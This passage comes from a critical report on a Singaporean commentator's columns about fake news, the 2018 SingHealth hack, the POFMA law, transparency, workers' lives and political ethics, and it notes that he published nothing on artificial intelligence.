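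Han advised governments only to understand all this before acting. His practical points are good. The argument about freedom is weaker, because people who forward a false health warning usually believe it, and a correction leaves them just as free to decide what to do. Han dismissed flagging false stories because companies could never flag more than a few. But a government may care mainly about a few damaging stories, in which case it doesn't need to catch the rest.

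He also thought that governments risked focusing on fake news when the decline of trusted sources of information was the bigger problem. According to RSIS's *Defeating just fake news would be a fake victory*, he argued in another column that technology companies had completely upended traditional media businesses, and that governments would achieve very little if they beat fake news but failed to stop that decline. This was much gloomier than his 2012 forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2017 commentary. If readers now insist on being their own gatekeepers, rescuing traditional media may not bring those readers back. He was hardly a neutral judge of how much newspapers matter, though SPH's later troubles bore out his worry about their finances.

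### The SingHealth hack

In July 2018 the government disclosed that hackers had copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from the computers of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. Singapore had been promoting itself as a "Smart Nation", the name of a programme to spread digital technology through public services and daily life. RSIS's *Singapore Needs to Get Smarter About Digital World* (2018) reports that Han called the hack an early lesson in failure for that programme. He saw a danger in embracing technology when people do not fully understand how it works or what the changes mean for them.

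This is a sensible general warning, but the hack is a poor example if he meant the public. A patient who understood SingHealth's computers perfectly could have done nothing to protect them. The argument applies better to the staff and managers who ran the system, and to officials deciding how much data to put in one place. In his 2022 column on phishing, in which criminals trick customers into handing over their bank details, he wanted a different remedy, judging by its headline. Banks would bear the losses, which would fall on the party best able to improve security.

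### POFMA and who decides what is false

Singapore's study of fake news led to the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, after a parliamentary select committee recommended legislation. Lai (2019), in *Online news sites must publish corrections on fake news*, reported Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's outline of the bill two days before it went to Parliament on 1 April 2019. Online news sites would have to publish corrections or warnings about false reports and, in extreme cases, remove them. The Act lets a minister order a correction to an online statement if the minister judges the statement false and thinks a correction is in the public interest. It covers statements of fact, not opinions.

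Critics objected mainly that ministers would be judging statements about their own government. Edwin Tong, the senior minister of state for law and health, answered them at a forum that RSIS and SPH, Han's two employers, organised with Singapore Management University. RSIS's *Govt's Powers in Fake News Bill Addressed* (2019) reports that Tong said the government must make the initial decision but that anyone who disagreed had a legal safeguard. He thought the powers were not very different from what people would expect of a government responding to any threat to society's safety.

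The argument for letting ministers act first is that a false rumour can do its damage before a court has heard anyone. The government's evidence was weak. FCCHK, the website of the Foreign Correspondents' Club in Hong Kong, noted that official papers gave examples of hateful and violent speech from Myanmar, Indonesia and Germany but few from Singapore. In The Straits Times, Tong dismissed the bill's opponents as a small group of people speaking in "a shrinking echo chamber". Parliament passed the law without amendment on 8 May.

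Han's column on the bill appeared on 28 April, ten days before the vote. RSIS's *Truth, Falsehood and Power* (2019) summarises his main point, that there was no definitive answer to whether the law would give ministers excessive power to curb free speech, because this was a matter of opinion. It depended partly on the law and partly on how one thought the government would act, so Han was applying the bill's own distinction between fact and opinion to the debate about it.

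He was right that nobody could yet know how ministers would use their power, but the bill already set out how much they would have. A minister would decide first, and anyone who disagreed would have to start the challenge. The law would also outlast the ministers who passed it, so even readers who trusted them completely had reason to worry about their successors. Han treated the question largely as one of trust, which made it sound more evenly balanced than it was. He may have felt that he could not usefully go further in a newspaper subject to the law.

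He returned to the subject on 6 October 2019, four days after POFMA came into force. The headline of his column, *Disinformation? Fight with Openness and Transparency* (Han, 2019), names a remedy that requires no power to order corrections. Han gave a reason for openness in July 2026, after a minister, Faishal Ibrahim, resigned. He wrote in *Faishal Ibrahim's resignation needs more transparency for proper closure* (2026) that without more information, the public had fallen back on speculation and ill-informed judgement. This is a good argument, and harder for governments to accept than POFMA because it makes them partly responsible for the rumours about them. Openness does not help against deliberate lies when the facts are already public.

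### Work and artificial intelligence

In his November 2019 column "Future of Work? Fix How We View it Today First", Han discussed a book of interviews, *Hard at Work: Life in Singapore*, although the title suggests a column about automation. About 100 students at the National University of Singapore (NUS) had interviewed 300 people about their jobs between 2013 and 2017, according to *Future of work?* (2019), a summary from Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

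NUS's *Future of work?* (2019) sets out what Han took from the interviews. Many Singaporeans worked long, hard hours and had little time for anything else. People who ran their own businesses worried constantly about making ends meet, and a motorcycle mechanic with his own repair shop talked about how difficult it was to retire comfortably. One Bangladeshi worker said the student interviewing him was the first Singaporean he had talked to, which showed Han how impersonal the country could seem to foreign workers. He concluded that workers knew more than people commonly thought and had more to offer than their labour. He recommended taking more interest in their lives, so that Singaporeans would see them as human beings again rather than as faceless economic units.

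That would be worth doing whatever happens to jobs, but it would not raise pay or shorten working hours. Neither university's summary covers machines replacing workers, so the column is not evidence of his view of automation.

None of the 93 titles on the RSIS list mentions artificial intelligence, and searches for a column by Han on the subject from 2023 to 2026 found none. He may have discussed it in a piece about something else, but this report has no published statement from him on what AI will do to jobs or schools, how governments should regulate it, or how dangerous it might be.

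His recent commentaries are mostly about political conduct. In April 2025 he wrote for RSIS that the chaos of Trump's return to office would not necessarily bring more danger. *Politics need to change in three fundamental ways*, published by CNA in January 2025 and by RSIS a few days later, is a broader complaint. Han wanted politicians to stop treating politics as a zero-sum contest. He also wanted them to stop presenting every election as a matter of national survival, because people who believe the country's future is at stake will excuse almost anything. And he thought politics should be less about power and more about ethics. He cited a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in which a median of 74 per cent of respondents thought elected officials did not care what people like them thought.

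Han admitted that there was no sure way to make leaders use power well. He put more faith in a political culture that demands high moral standards than in checks and balances, but did not explain how a country without such a culture could acquire one. He listed a "blatant disregard for truth during campaigning" among the recent excesses. In 2017 he had attributed the spread of falsehoods mainly to the internet and the freedom it gave readers. This time he blamed politicians and did not mention social media.
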